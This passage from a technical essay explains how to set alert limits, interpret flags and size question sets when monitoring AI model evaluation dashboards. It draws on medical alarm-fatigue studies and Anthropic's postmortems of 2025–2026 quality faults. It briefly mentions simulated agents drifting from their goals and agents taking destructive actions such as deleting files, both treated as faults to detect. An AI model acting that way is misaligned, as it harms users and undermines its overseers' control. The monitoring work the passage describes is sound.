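*Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated* (Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon, 2005) gives corrected limits for teams without large samples. A corrected limit restores the 5% false alarm rate but makes the test less sensitive. With 100 baseline days, the chance of catching a 1 SD fall in all 40 independent metrics drops from 95% to 79%, and the chance for a 3 SD fall in just one metric drops from 25% to 17%.

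*Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers* (2021) proposes a chart that uses only the variances and ignores the correlations. This chart needs a shorter baseline, but its standard cut-off doesn't suit correlated metrics. If every pair of metrics had a correlation of 0.5, that cut-off would flag about 19% of healthy days. The team would have to set a new cut-off by running the chart on past data from healthy periods. The chart also could not detect an unusual pair of values like the one in the coding and maths example.

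A model update can make the matrix obsolete even if every metric keeps the same mean and spread. Suppose the correlation between the coding and maths scores drops from 0.8 to 0.4 in a new version that is just as good. A joint test that still assumes 0.8 would flag about 20% of healthy days, while the separate limits would flag each metric as often as before. Medicine has a similar difficulty. Lado‐Baleato, Roca‐Pardiñas and colleagues (2025) point out that the shape of a joint region can change with a patient's age or sex.

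Public benchmark results can't supply the missing correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores on ten benchmarks across 156 models. So models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, but this doesn't show that one model's scores rise and fall together from day to day.

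Even the correlations across models may change over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the main factor across four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 to early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### What a joint flag leaves out

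A joint flag doesn't show which metric to investigate, but the team can remove each metric in turn and see how far D² falls. For the pair with coding at 82% and maths at 68%, D² falls from 10 to 1 whichever metric the team removes, so the calculation can't show whether coding is unusually high or maths unusually low. Software can offer clues for larger datasets. Seldon describes a detector that is trained to distinguish new data from reference data, then shows which features it relied on.

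The distance also doesn't show the direction of a change. *Hippocampal abnormality and response to vagus nerve stimulation in epilepsy*, which applied the distance to brain scans, notes that a high value can reflect either shrinkage or enlargement. On a dashboard, a large improvement can raise D² as much as a large decline.

Medical laboratories rarely use joint regions, for similar reasons. *Nonparametric Rectangular Prediction Regions for Setting Reference Regions in Laboratory Medicine* (Lucagbo and Mathew, 2024) states that the usual elliptical regions are hard to interpret, can miss a patient with only one or two extreme results, and don't show which test caused a flag. It quotes an earlier assessment that such regions have "only a marginal role" in laboratory practice. Most applications involve no more than three tests.

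Lucagbo and Mathew propose rectangular regions instead. Each test keeps its own lower and upper limits, which are just wide enough that 95% of healthy people fall within all of them. They find the width by repeatedly resampling healthy results and recording the largest deviation each time, much like the daily maxima in the previous section. In their simulations of two or three tests, 50 healthy people were enough for coverage of about 93% to 96%. A doctor can see which result is outside its limits, but this method cannot detect an abnormal combination of two results that are each within their limits.

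### Groups and patterns

Grouping related metrics gives a team some of the benefits of a joint test. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, sorts about 15 metrics into five groups, such as capability and safety. Each group has one score with its own limit, and a Mahalanobis test checks the five scores together. The team needs to estimate only 15 variances and covariances. Shukla also calculates how much each group contributed to a joint flag.

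In simulations of an agent drifting from its goal, Shukla's monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and detected the drift in 5.6 seconds, compared with 4.5% and 12.3 seconds for fixed limits. But the false-alarm rate was 2.8% with group limits alone and 3.1% with the joint test alone. A monitor that raises an alarm when either test does can't have fewer false alarms than either one alone, unless the limits or the way of counting alarms also changed. Shukla doesn't explain the difference, so the figures are weak evidence for combining the tests.

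For the example dashboard, the team converts each reading to SDs, reverses the sign where a higher number is worse, and averages the readings in each of the four groups. It then gives half of a 5% daily false-alarm allowance to the four averages and half to the 40 individual metrics. The resulting limits are 2.7 SD for each average, using the average's own SD, and 3.4 SD for each metric.

If the metrics are independent, the ability average detects a 1 SD fall in all 14 ability metrics on 84% of days, compared with 41% for the joint test and 17% for Bonferroni limits. Adding the average lowers the chance of flagging a single metric that falls by 3 SD from 41% to 34%. The individual limits are still necessary because a 3 SD fall in one metric moves the ability average by only 0.2 of a single metric's SD.

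Shared variation weakens this method too. If the 14 ability metrics have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average detects the 1 SD fall on only about 9% of days. Subtracting a frozen model's scores can help if most of the shared variation comes from the test conditions.

Grouping also makes it easier to interpret metrics together, as a doctor reads a blood count. Low haemoglobin shows that a patient has anaemia, and the size of the red cells helps to explain it. Small cells suggest a lack of iron, while large ones suggest a lack of vitamin B12 or folate. Similarly, a rise in refusals of harmless requests suggests that the model has become stricter if compliance with harmful requests falls. If both rise, the model may have become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, or the judge model may have changed.

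With 780 pairs of metrics, some odd combination will turn up on almost any healthy day, so the team should write down the patterns it cares about before looking at the readings. Any pattern that can raise a flag by itself also needs a share of the false-alarm allowance.

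## What to do when a metric is flagged

An engineer responding to a flag needs to know how likely it is to indicate a real fault. That depends on how common faults are as well as on the alert limits.

### The predictive value of a flag

For a dashboard, Bayes' rule gives the predictive value, the share of flags that are real, as

predictive value = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is the share of days with a real fault, s is the chance of a flag on a faulty day (the sensitivity), and f is the chance of a flag on a healthy day (the daily false-alarm rate).

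Suppose the model on the example dashboard has a real fault on one day in 100. Out of 10,000 days, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are healthy. With limits at the central 95% on 40 independent metrics, 87% of the healthy days, or about 8,630, have at least one flag. Even if every faulty day also has a flag, only 100 of the roughly 8,730 flagged days are faulty. The predictive value is 1.1%, only slightly above the 1% chance of a fault on any given day.

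Now suppose stricter limits reduce false alarms to 5% of healthy days and the dashboard flags 80% of faulty days. With 100 faulty days and 9,900 healthy ones, it flags 80 faulty days and 495 healthy ones. The predictive value, the share of flagged days that are faulty, is therefore 80/575, or 14%. Reading a 5% false-alarm rate as a 95% chance that a flag is real ignores how rare faults are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

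With the same limits, 64% of flags would be real if faults occurred on one day in ten, and 1.6% would be real if faults occurred on one day in 1,000. The fault rate can also change from week to week. If one update in five introduces a fault, a flag on the day after an update has an 80% chance of being real.

Doctors make this adjustment informally. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* (2010), 87 primary-care doctors estimated how likely disease was before they saw the test results, and those expectations strongly affected how they interpreted an abnormal one. A team can do the same with a base rate from its own records, but it should write the number down in advance. Otherwise, an engineer who is confident in the model can dismiss any flag.

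A detector tested on data with many faults looks better than it will be in use. *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026) summarises an experiment in which faults were present in 27% to 41% of the periods scored. The best detector had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and predictive value) of 0.906. Its score dropped to 0.670 when recalculated as if faults were present in only 5% of periods.

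### Are half of abnormal blood results false?

Naugler and Ma estimated what share of abnormal test results in family medicine are false in *More than half of abnormal results from laboratory tests* (2018). Naugler and Wyonch explain the reasoning in *What the Doctor Ordered* (2019). About 9% of results from tests that family doctors ordered in Calgary in 2015 were abnormal. Reference intervals should make 5% of results abnormal in healthy people, so about 56% (5/9) of the abnormal results could be false.

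The calculation assumes that nearly all the tests were on healthy people. If some patients were ill, the healthy ones produced fewer than five false results per 100 tests, but the effect is small. If 60% of ill patients' results were abnormal, about 7% of the tests must have been on ill patients, and 52% of the abnormal results would be false.

A more important assumption is that each test flags 5% of healthy people. Some laboratory limits are looser, and some tests use decision limits instead of reference intervals. If the true rate were 4%, which was the overall rate of abnormal results in the Oklahoma screening data, the false share would be 44%. Nobody followed the Calgary patients to find out who was ill, so "about half" is a rough estimate.

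Naugler and Wyonch also cite a year of test orders from 1,340 family doctors. The share of abnormal results fell as doctors ordered more tests on one form, dropping to nearly 5% on the longest forms. One would expect this if doctors choose tests less selectively when they order many at once.

A dashboard team can do the same subtraction. With 95% limits on 40 metrics, it can expect two false flags a day. If it records an average of 2.5 flags a day, about 80% of them are false, assuming the limits are accurate. The calculation doesn't identify which flags are real.

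### How people respond to uninformative alarms

False positives create follow-up work, as studies of medical tests show. *Added value and cascade effects of inflammatory marker tests* (2019) estimated that 1,000 such tests in UK primary care produce 236 false positives, followed within six months by 710 extra appointments with a family doctor and 24 extra referrals. For liver tests in patients with high blood pressure, *Liver function tests in patients with hypertension in primary care* (2024) put the figures at 261 false positives, 496 extra consultations and 26 referrals. Both studies compared patients who had abnormal results but no disease with patients who had normal results. The first group may have been less healthy in other ways, so the tests may not have caused all the extra visits.

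Frequent false alarms may also make people slower to respond to real ones. The best evidence comes from hospital monitors. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2.56 million alarms in five adult intensive care units over 31 days, of which 381,560 were audible (187 per bed per day). Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

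*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015) measured the effect on staff. Researchers filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward needed action. The researchers timed the nurses' responses to 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half and to three-quarters of these alarms.

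| Alarms needing no action, same patient, previous two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: three-quarters | Ward: half | Ward: three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, responses were slower throughout after many uninformative alarms. On the ward, the median response was no slower in the group with the most uninformative alarms, but the slowest responses took much longer. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, so fatigue is only one possible explanation. Some nurses may also have judged correctly that a particular child's alarms were harmless.

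*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a larger study at a children's hospital, found even fewer useful alarms. Becker's Hospital Review reported that 50 of 11,745 alarms, about one in 235, needed action, and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

Useful alerts can be even rarer in security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on computer networks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. It says that some analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, and others by skimming according to the severity score that the software assigns. Both habits leave gaps that a skilled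 attacker can use. The equivalent on a dashboard would be muting a noisy metric and forgetting about it.

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that watches health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. Its reviewers faced thousands of alerts a day and abandoned them. They looked instead wherever intuition or the news suggested, so they missed events in smaller regions. When the alerts were uninteresting, the reviewers also couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were wrong.

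The group replaced the alerts with a list ranked by how unusual each data point was, and reported a 54-fold increase in reviewers' speed over three months. Only three people did the reviewing, and the baseline was a period when they mostly searched by hand, so the figure is weak evidence of how ranking compares with well-set alerts. But a dashboard can easily adopt the method by listing its metrics by distance from the mean every morning, including on days without flags.

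There is much less evidence on machine-learning teams. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of methods for monitoring and auditing deployed models, and found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them in realistic production. Netflix's concern that false positives would erode developers' trust suggests that similar problems occur in software. But a nurse may hear more alarms in an hour than a 40-metric dashboard raises in a week, and it is unclear how quickly two false flags a day would wear out an engineer.

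### What a rerun adds

The easiest way to raise the predictive value is to rerun the test before involving more people. Suppose a healthy model fails the rerun 5% of the time and a faulty one 90%. The model then fails the rerun on 72 of the 80 flagged days when it is faulty, and on about 25 of the 495 flagged days when it is healthy. This raises the predictive value from 14% to 72/97, or 74%.

If the rerun passes, the chance of a fault drops to 1.7%. This is still above the original 1%, so the team can close the flag but should keep monitoring the metric.

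Before rerunning the evaluation, the team has to choose the number of reruns and the rule for interpreting the results. The table compares several rules, assuming the reruns are independent.

| Response to a flag | Faulty days escalated | False escalations a year | Share of escalations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at once | 80% | 18 | 14% |
| One rerun, escalate if it fails | 72% | 0.9 | 74% |
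| Two reruns, escalate if either fails | 79% | 1.8 | 62% |
| Two reruns, escalate if both fail | 65% | 0.05 | 98% |
| Up to ten reruns, stop at the first pass | 28% | Almost none | Almost 100% |

The last rule is "rerun until it passes", the habit that laboratories developed with their controls. A faulty model that fails 90% of reruns has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten. With no cap on reruns, it will eventually pass, so the sensitivity falls to zero.

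The 90% figure is also too high for a small fault. If the pass rate has fallen by 4 points, a rerun on 400 questions with 95% limits fails only about 52% of the time, so requiring a failed rerun would discard nearly half of the real flags. Using about 1,050 questions would raise the failure rate back to 90%. Because reruns are rare, a team can make them larger than the daily test.

### When a rerun repeats the same error

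A rerun is independent evidence only if it replaces whatever caused the first reading.

| Possible cause of the flag | Rerun that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Chance in the model's answers | Any rerun |
| An unusually hard draw of questions | Fresh questions |
| A busy or faulty server | The same test on another machine or at another time |
| A change in the judge model | A second judge, or answers that people have already scored |

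Rerunning the same questions can make a second false alarm much more likely. Suppose the team draws 400 new questions each day, and the model always solves 70% of such questions, never solves 10%, and solves the other 20% half the time. The draw of questions then accounts for about 69% of the variance in the daily score. A healthy model that scores below its lower limit will do so again about 32% of the time if the team reruns the same 400 questions, compared with 2.5% if it uses fresh ones. If healthy models failed 32% of reruns instead of 5%, a failed rerun would raise the predictive value only to 31%.

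If a test uses the same questions every day, its scores don't vary because of which questions were picked, so rerunning the original questions is a fine way to check whether the flag was due to chance. But rerunning them can't reveal that a question has stopped working, for example because a website it relies on has changed.

A faulty grader can make a rerun much less informative even if it causes few of the false flags. If one false flag in ten comes from a grader that has become stricter, a healthy model flagged for that reason will fail every rerun that uses the same grader. The probability that a model failing the rerun has a real problem then drops from 74% to 50%.

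Repeating a measurement sometimes adds almost no new data. Naugler and Wyonch cite guidance that doctors should wait 12 weeks before repeating a total cholesterol test, because cholesterol changes slowly. A 30-day average also changes slowly, since it shares 29 of its days with the previous day's average, so the team should look at the newest day by itself.

### Regression to the mean

After an extreme reading, the next one is usually closer to the average even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. In the running example, a healthy model averages 80%, but its readings below the lower limit average 75.3%. Reruns average 80%, so the score seems to recover by an average of 4.7 points. If an engineer restarted a server before the rerun, the restart will seem to have caused the recovery.

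A faulty model also seems to recover when it is rerun. If the true pass rate has dropped to 76%, flagged readings average about 74.5% and reruns average 76%. A team that compares the rerun with the flagged reading will see an improvement and may close the flag. The team should compare the rerun with the 80% baseline and use only the rerun to estimate the size of the drop.

The same effect probably helps explain why some repeat blood tests come back normal. *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)* (2023), a UK audit, included 174 patients who were tested to follow up an earlier abnormal result. The new result was abnormal for 49.4% of them. Some of the others had presumably recovered or received treatment.

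### A procedure for each flag

A team could handle an ordinary flag in four steps.

1. Check the measuring system. Did every question run, and did any time out? Has the grader, the test or the server changed? Is the frozen model's score normal?
2. Rerun the test once on fresh questions, using more of them than usual.
3. Look at how far the readings are from the baseline, and at related metrics.
4. Escalate if the evidence still points to a fault. Otherwise, close the flag and record the reason.

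The team should check the measuring system first, because the check takes minutes and a rerun on a broken system would repeat the error. The team should also save the questions, answers and scores behind each flag. Anjum recommends keeping the data that led to an alarm so that engineers can later run a modified detector on the same input.

A reading far beyond its limit is much stronger evidence of a fault than one just past it. If a fault lowers the pass rate by 4 points, or 2 standard deviations, a reading z standard deviations below the healthy mean is e^(2z − 2) times as likely from the faulty model as from a healthy one. That ratio is 7 for a reading of 76%, 55 for 74% and 403 for 72%. If this metric had such a fault on one day in 100, the chance of a fault would be 7% at a reading of 76%, 36% at 74% and 80% at 72%.

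Medical alerts show a similar pattern. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built a system that flags unusual treatment decisions in the records of heart-surgery patients. Fifteen experts assessed 222 alerts and judged between 25% and 66% of them justified, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was. Alerts for the most unusual decisions were justified most often. The system raised an alert only if the decision still looked unusual at the next time step, which is much like rerunning an evaluation before acting on a flag.

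Distance also matters when a rerun passes. Suppose the first reading is 75.0% and the rerun is 76.4%, just inside the lower limit of 76.1%. By the same formula, the faulty model is 20 times as likely as the healthy one to produce the first reading and five times as likely to produce the rerun. Together, the readings raise a 1% chance of a fault to about 50%, so the team shouldn't close this flag. If faults usually affect a single metric and could be in any of the 40, the starting chance for this metric is far lower than 1%, and the same two readings would raise it only to about 2%.

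Comparing a flagged metric with related ones can help show whether the flag is a false alarm. In a hospital study by Drew and colleagues, nurse scientists classed an alarm for a stopped heart as false if blood pressure in the arteries had not dropped, or if any of seven electrical traces showed a heartbeat. The bedside screen displayed only two of those traces. If a dashboard shows a sharp drop in coding tasks solved, the team could check whether other coding test scores fell and whether the model's tool calls are failing. Agreement between two metrics is weaker evidence if they share a grader or a server.

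### Warnings and actions

A team can't treat every flag as an emergency, so it helps to have two tiers of alerts. The limits below come from the false-alarm allowances worked out earlier. The warning limit gives one false flag in 30 days across the dashboard.

| | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One metric beyond 3.3 SD | A failed rerun, a metric beyond 4 SD, or a warning on a metric that skips the rerun |
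| False alarms | About one a month | About two a year |
| Owner | The engineer on evaluation duty that week | An on-call manager who can withdraw the model |
| Response | Follow the four steps within a working day | Pause the rollout or restore the previous version within an hour, then investigate |

The owner of a flagged metric should be a named person. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing monitoring methods rarely connect a signal from a running model to an accountable person.

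Written instructions seem to help, though not enough by themselves. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) studied intensive care nurses before and after they received a manual on alarms. Nurses responded effectively, meaning they checked the alarm and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor, to 38.9% of alarms before the manual and 46.9% after, still less than half. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes of the improvement.

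The rerun should be skipped when waiting for it would do more harm than an unnecessary response. If p is the predictive value, L is the harm from waiting when the fault is real, and C is the cost of responding to a false alarm, the team should act at once if roughly

p × L > (1 − p) × C

At a predictive value of 14%, acting immediately is justified if delaying the response to a real problem would do more than about six times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. This might apply to metrics for compliance with the most dangerous requests, disclosure of one user's data to another, and destructive actions by an agent, such as deleting files. Acting immediately on three such metrics, flagged only when they get worse, would add about one false action every two years. The list has to stay short, and the first response should be easy to reverse. For example, the team can restore the previous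 version immediately and rerun the test while users are on that version.

Hospitals face the same choice with patient-monitor alarms. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* (2019), a commentary on Drew and colleagues' data, notes that true alarms for a stopped heart or ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping) need immediate attention, while the right response to the other four alarm types is less clear. Accuracy ranged from 3.3% for the least reliable type to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, so a single predictive value for the whole system would have been misleading. A dashboard team should likewise keep separate records for each group of metrics.

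A fault that lasts a week should lead to only one investigation, even if the metric is flagged every day. Drew and colleagues found that patients with a persistent irregular heart rhythm set off repeated alarms, and recommend sounding one only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops. Similarly, a dashboard can keep one flag open until the metric returns to normal, and notify the owner again only if the metric gets clearly worse.

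When the owner closes a flag, they should record whether the cause was a real fault, a problem with the measuring system or, apparently, chance. The team can then replace the assumed predictive value with a measured one, though at one warning a month it will need about two years to collect 25 cases. The record leaves out faults that the dashboard failed to flag, so the team can't use it to estimate sensitivity.

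## Checking that real faults are still caught

A real fault can go unflagged for weeks when the alert limits are wide. On 400 fresh questions a day, a lasting 3-point fall in the pass rate is 1.5 standard deviations (SD). With the 3.3 SD limits that allow one false flag in 30 days, the dashboard would flag the fall on about 3% of days, so the team would wait about a month on average for the first flag.

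Wide alert limits are only one reason a fault can be missed. Anthropic has published two accounts of faults that its evaluations failed to reveal, and most of those faults were missed for other reasons.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

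The other two bugs began in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the system drop the most likely token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

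Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to a small "canary" group first. But its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

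Noise alone could have hidden the routing error for most of August. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a pass rate of 80% would have dropped by only 0.64 points, about a third of an SD on the 400-question test. Detecting that drop with 80% sensitivity would take about 31,000 fresh questions. In the worst hour, the pass rate would have dropped by 13 points if every misrouted request had failed, which would be easy to see. But if misrouting had lowered each misrouted request's chance of success from 80% to 70%, the drop in that hour would have been 1.6 points.

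A test that reached Claude only through correctly configured servers would not have detected the routing error. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that testing outside the affected servers was part of the problem. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters.

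### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes faults that came from the software around the models. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long pauses could make the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. The tests had measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter, and it reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.

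The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without remembering why it had made earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

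A benchmark that runs each task from start to finish in a new session never includes an hour's pause, so this bug cannot affect its pass rate, whatever the alert limits or the number of tasks. Records of real sessions were more informative. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but it describes similar symptoms.

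The third change, on 16 April, was a prompt edit that told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had tested the edit for weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it chose to run. While investigating complaints, it ran more kinds of evaluation and removed lines from the prompt to see what each line did. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the edit, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

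The original set of evaluations was too narrow, though noise may have helped hide the drop. Anthropic does not say how many questions it used, and a test with a few hundred could easily miss a 3-point drop. A single bad result from a broad set of evaluations can also be due to chance. Here the drop appeared in two models, and removing a line from a prompt is easy, so Anthropic had good reason to act without stronger proof.

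The table sorts the six faults by the most likely reason the evaluations failed to prevent them. Anthropic does not classify them this way, so the middle column is an inference from its accounts.

| Fault | Where the failure lay | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Noise, and probably tests that did not measure the fault | Many more questions, sent through the live servers |
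| Unexpected characters | No suitable metric | A count of such characters in replies to English prompts |
| Compiler fault | No suitable metric, and noise | A comparison of the chips' output with a correct calculation |
| Lower reasoning effort | The limit on acceptable loss | A maximum loss chosen from evidence about users |
| Deleted reasoning | No suitable metric | Test sessions that pause for an hour |
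| Prompt edit | Too few kinds of test, and possibly noise | A broad set of tests for every prompt change |

Of the six faults, a stricter limit could have stopped only the change in reasoning effort. For the other five, tighter limits would mainly have added false alarms. Anthropic's remedies after the 2026 faults mostly aim to test more widely and expose fewer users to a fault. They include having more staff use the public version, running broad evaluations for each model at every prompt change, and releasing risky changes gradually.

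Users noticed the problems first both times. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), says detailed user reports helped isolate the 2025 bugs. A team can add its complaint rate to the dashboard, but complaints vary too, and in both cases Anthropic had trouble telling the early reports from normal variation. Late detection can also lose customers. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions.

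### Choosing the number of questions

The team can plan for noise by first choosing the smallest change that matters, then calculating how many questions are needed to detect it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends separating statistical from engineering importance at this stage.

Suppose the normal pass rate is 58%, as on MarginLab's tracker, and the team wants to catch a 3-point fall. If it knows the baseline precisely, the number of independent questions it needs is

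n = (z_limit + z_sensitivity)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the normal pass rate, δ is the smallest material change and z_limit is the distance of the alert limit from the mean in SDs. For 80% sensitivity, z_sensitivity is 0.84, because the average reading after the fall must lie 0.84 SD beyond the limit for 80% of readings to cross it. With 95% limits,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.58 × 0.42 / 0.03² ≈ 2,100

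| Fall from 58% | Questions needed, 95% limits | Questions needed, 3.23 SD limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,100 | 40,400 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 10,100 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 4,500 |
| 5 points | 770 | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 190 | 400 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni limit for 40 metrics, which more than doubles the number of results needed to keep the same sensitivity. At 50 tasks a day, collecting 2,100 results would take six weeks. If we treat a month's 655 runs as independent, they have only a 34% chance of revealing a 3-point fall at 95% limits.

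These figures are minimums. If the baseline comes from a single earlier run of the same size on different questions, each run needs twice as many questions. Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so a test built that way needs about nine times as many questions as one with independent questions to reach the same precision.

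Adding questions does not reduce variation between days. If healthy days also vary by 1 point for other reasons, the sensitivity of the 2,100-question test drops from 80% to about 54%. Even unlimited questions would raise it only to 85%. The team should therefore estimate this variation from a pilot and add a margin.

### Reusing the same questions

Comparing two runs on the same questions reduces the number needed, because the difficulty of each question affects both runs. Questions with the same result in both runs give no information about which run was better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) turns this into a formula for the smallest change that a comparison detects 80% of the time at the 5% level:

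smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √(d/n)

where d is the share of questions whose results differ between the runs. If d is 15%, the team needs about 1,300 questions to detect a 3-point change, compared with about 4,200 per run if it uses different questions each time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that treating the runs as independent inflates the estimate of how many questions a team needs.

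After many runs of the same questions, the team knows how often a healthy model solves each one, so the only remaining noise is the randomness in today's answers. If two healthy runs would disagree on 15% of questions, the number of questions needed drops further, to about 650 with 95% limits or 1,400 with limits at 3.23 SD. This reduction applies only to faults that affect those questions. A larger set of fresh questions might include a kind of task that the fixed set lacks.

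Paired tests with very few tasks still miss many real changes. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) used 60 tasks per benchmark, and its test needed at least six changed results, all in the same direction, to reach significance. If each change were equally likely to go either way, five would all go the same way 6% of the time, which is too often for a 5% test, while six would do so 3% of the time. The test would therefore have missed an improvement on 5% of tasks about 92% of the time. Even a true 10% improvement, which averages six changed results, would pass only 56% of the time, because chance would often leave fewer than six.

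The team can also ask each question several times. In Miller's formula, the variance that each question contributes to a comparison of models A and B is

ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, σ² is the randomness in a model's answers, and K is the number of answers per question. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Asking 1,980 different questions once each, which takes the same number of answers, would lower it to 4.2 points, so repeating questions makes most sense when good ones are scarce. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually exceeds the variation due to the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question is worthwhile on many existing tests.

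Lowering the model's temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. It changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure, and in another of Miller's examples it triples the part of the variance that repeated answers cannot remove.

### When the sample is very large

Metrics from live use can have the opposite problem, flagging changes that few users would notice. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests and the team scores a million requests a day. Sampling error is then about 0.02 points, and 95% limits based on it are 4.96% and 5.04%. A rise to 5.1% would almost certainly raise a flag.

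The team can require a fall to reach a minimum size, as well as statistical evidence, before raising an alert. That minimum should be below the smallest material change, because random error makes about half of all estimates smaller than the true change. If the team ignores every estimate under 3 points, it will miss about half of true 3-point falls. A minimum of 2 points avoids this. It makes no difference on the 2,100-question test, where the 95% limit is already 2.1 points from the mean, but on a test with a million questions it filters out nearly all 1-point falls and keeps nearly all 3-point falls.

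Research on "harmful shifts" builds the same idea into the alarm. Many drift detectors raise an alarm when incoming data change in any way, such as when more users write in Spanish. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, instead look for changes that increase a model's errors. They start from a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which raises an alarm when

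lower bound on the error rate since launch > upper bound on the baseline error rate + tolerance

If the upper bound on the baseline error rate is 43% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the average error rate since launch exceeds 45%. This lower bound is anytime-valid, meaning it holds however often the team checks it, but the average responds slowly to a fault that begins long after launch, as in GLIDE's simulation.

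The method also requires information about which answers were wrong, and in live use that may arrive late or never. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the errors. They then use past data to set a cut-off that separates likely large errors from small ones, and track how many new cases have estimates above it. The second model can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most cases in roughly the right order.

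They tested this separation on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, where the error estimates explained less than 30% of the variation in true errors. In simulated use, the cut-off still found between 40% and 90% of the large errors. Usually less than a quarter of the cases it picked were wrong picks, but in some tests the share reached 40%. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrong picks do not become more common after launch. The experiments used simple prediction models, so a team would have to recheck that assumption for a language model.

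### Metrics without statistical limits

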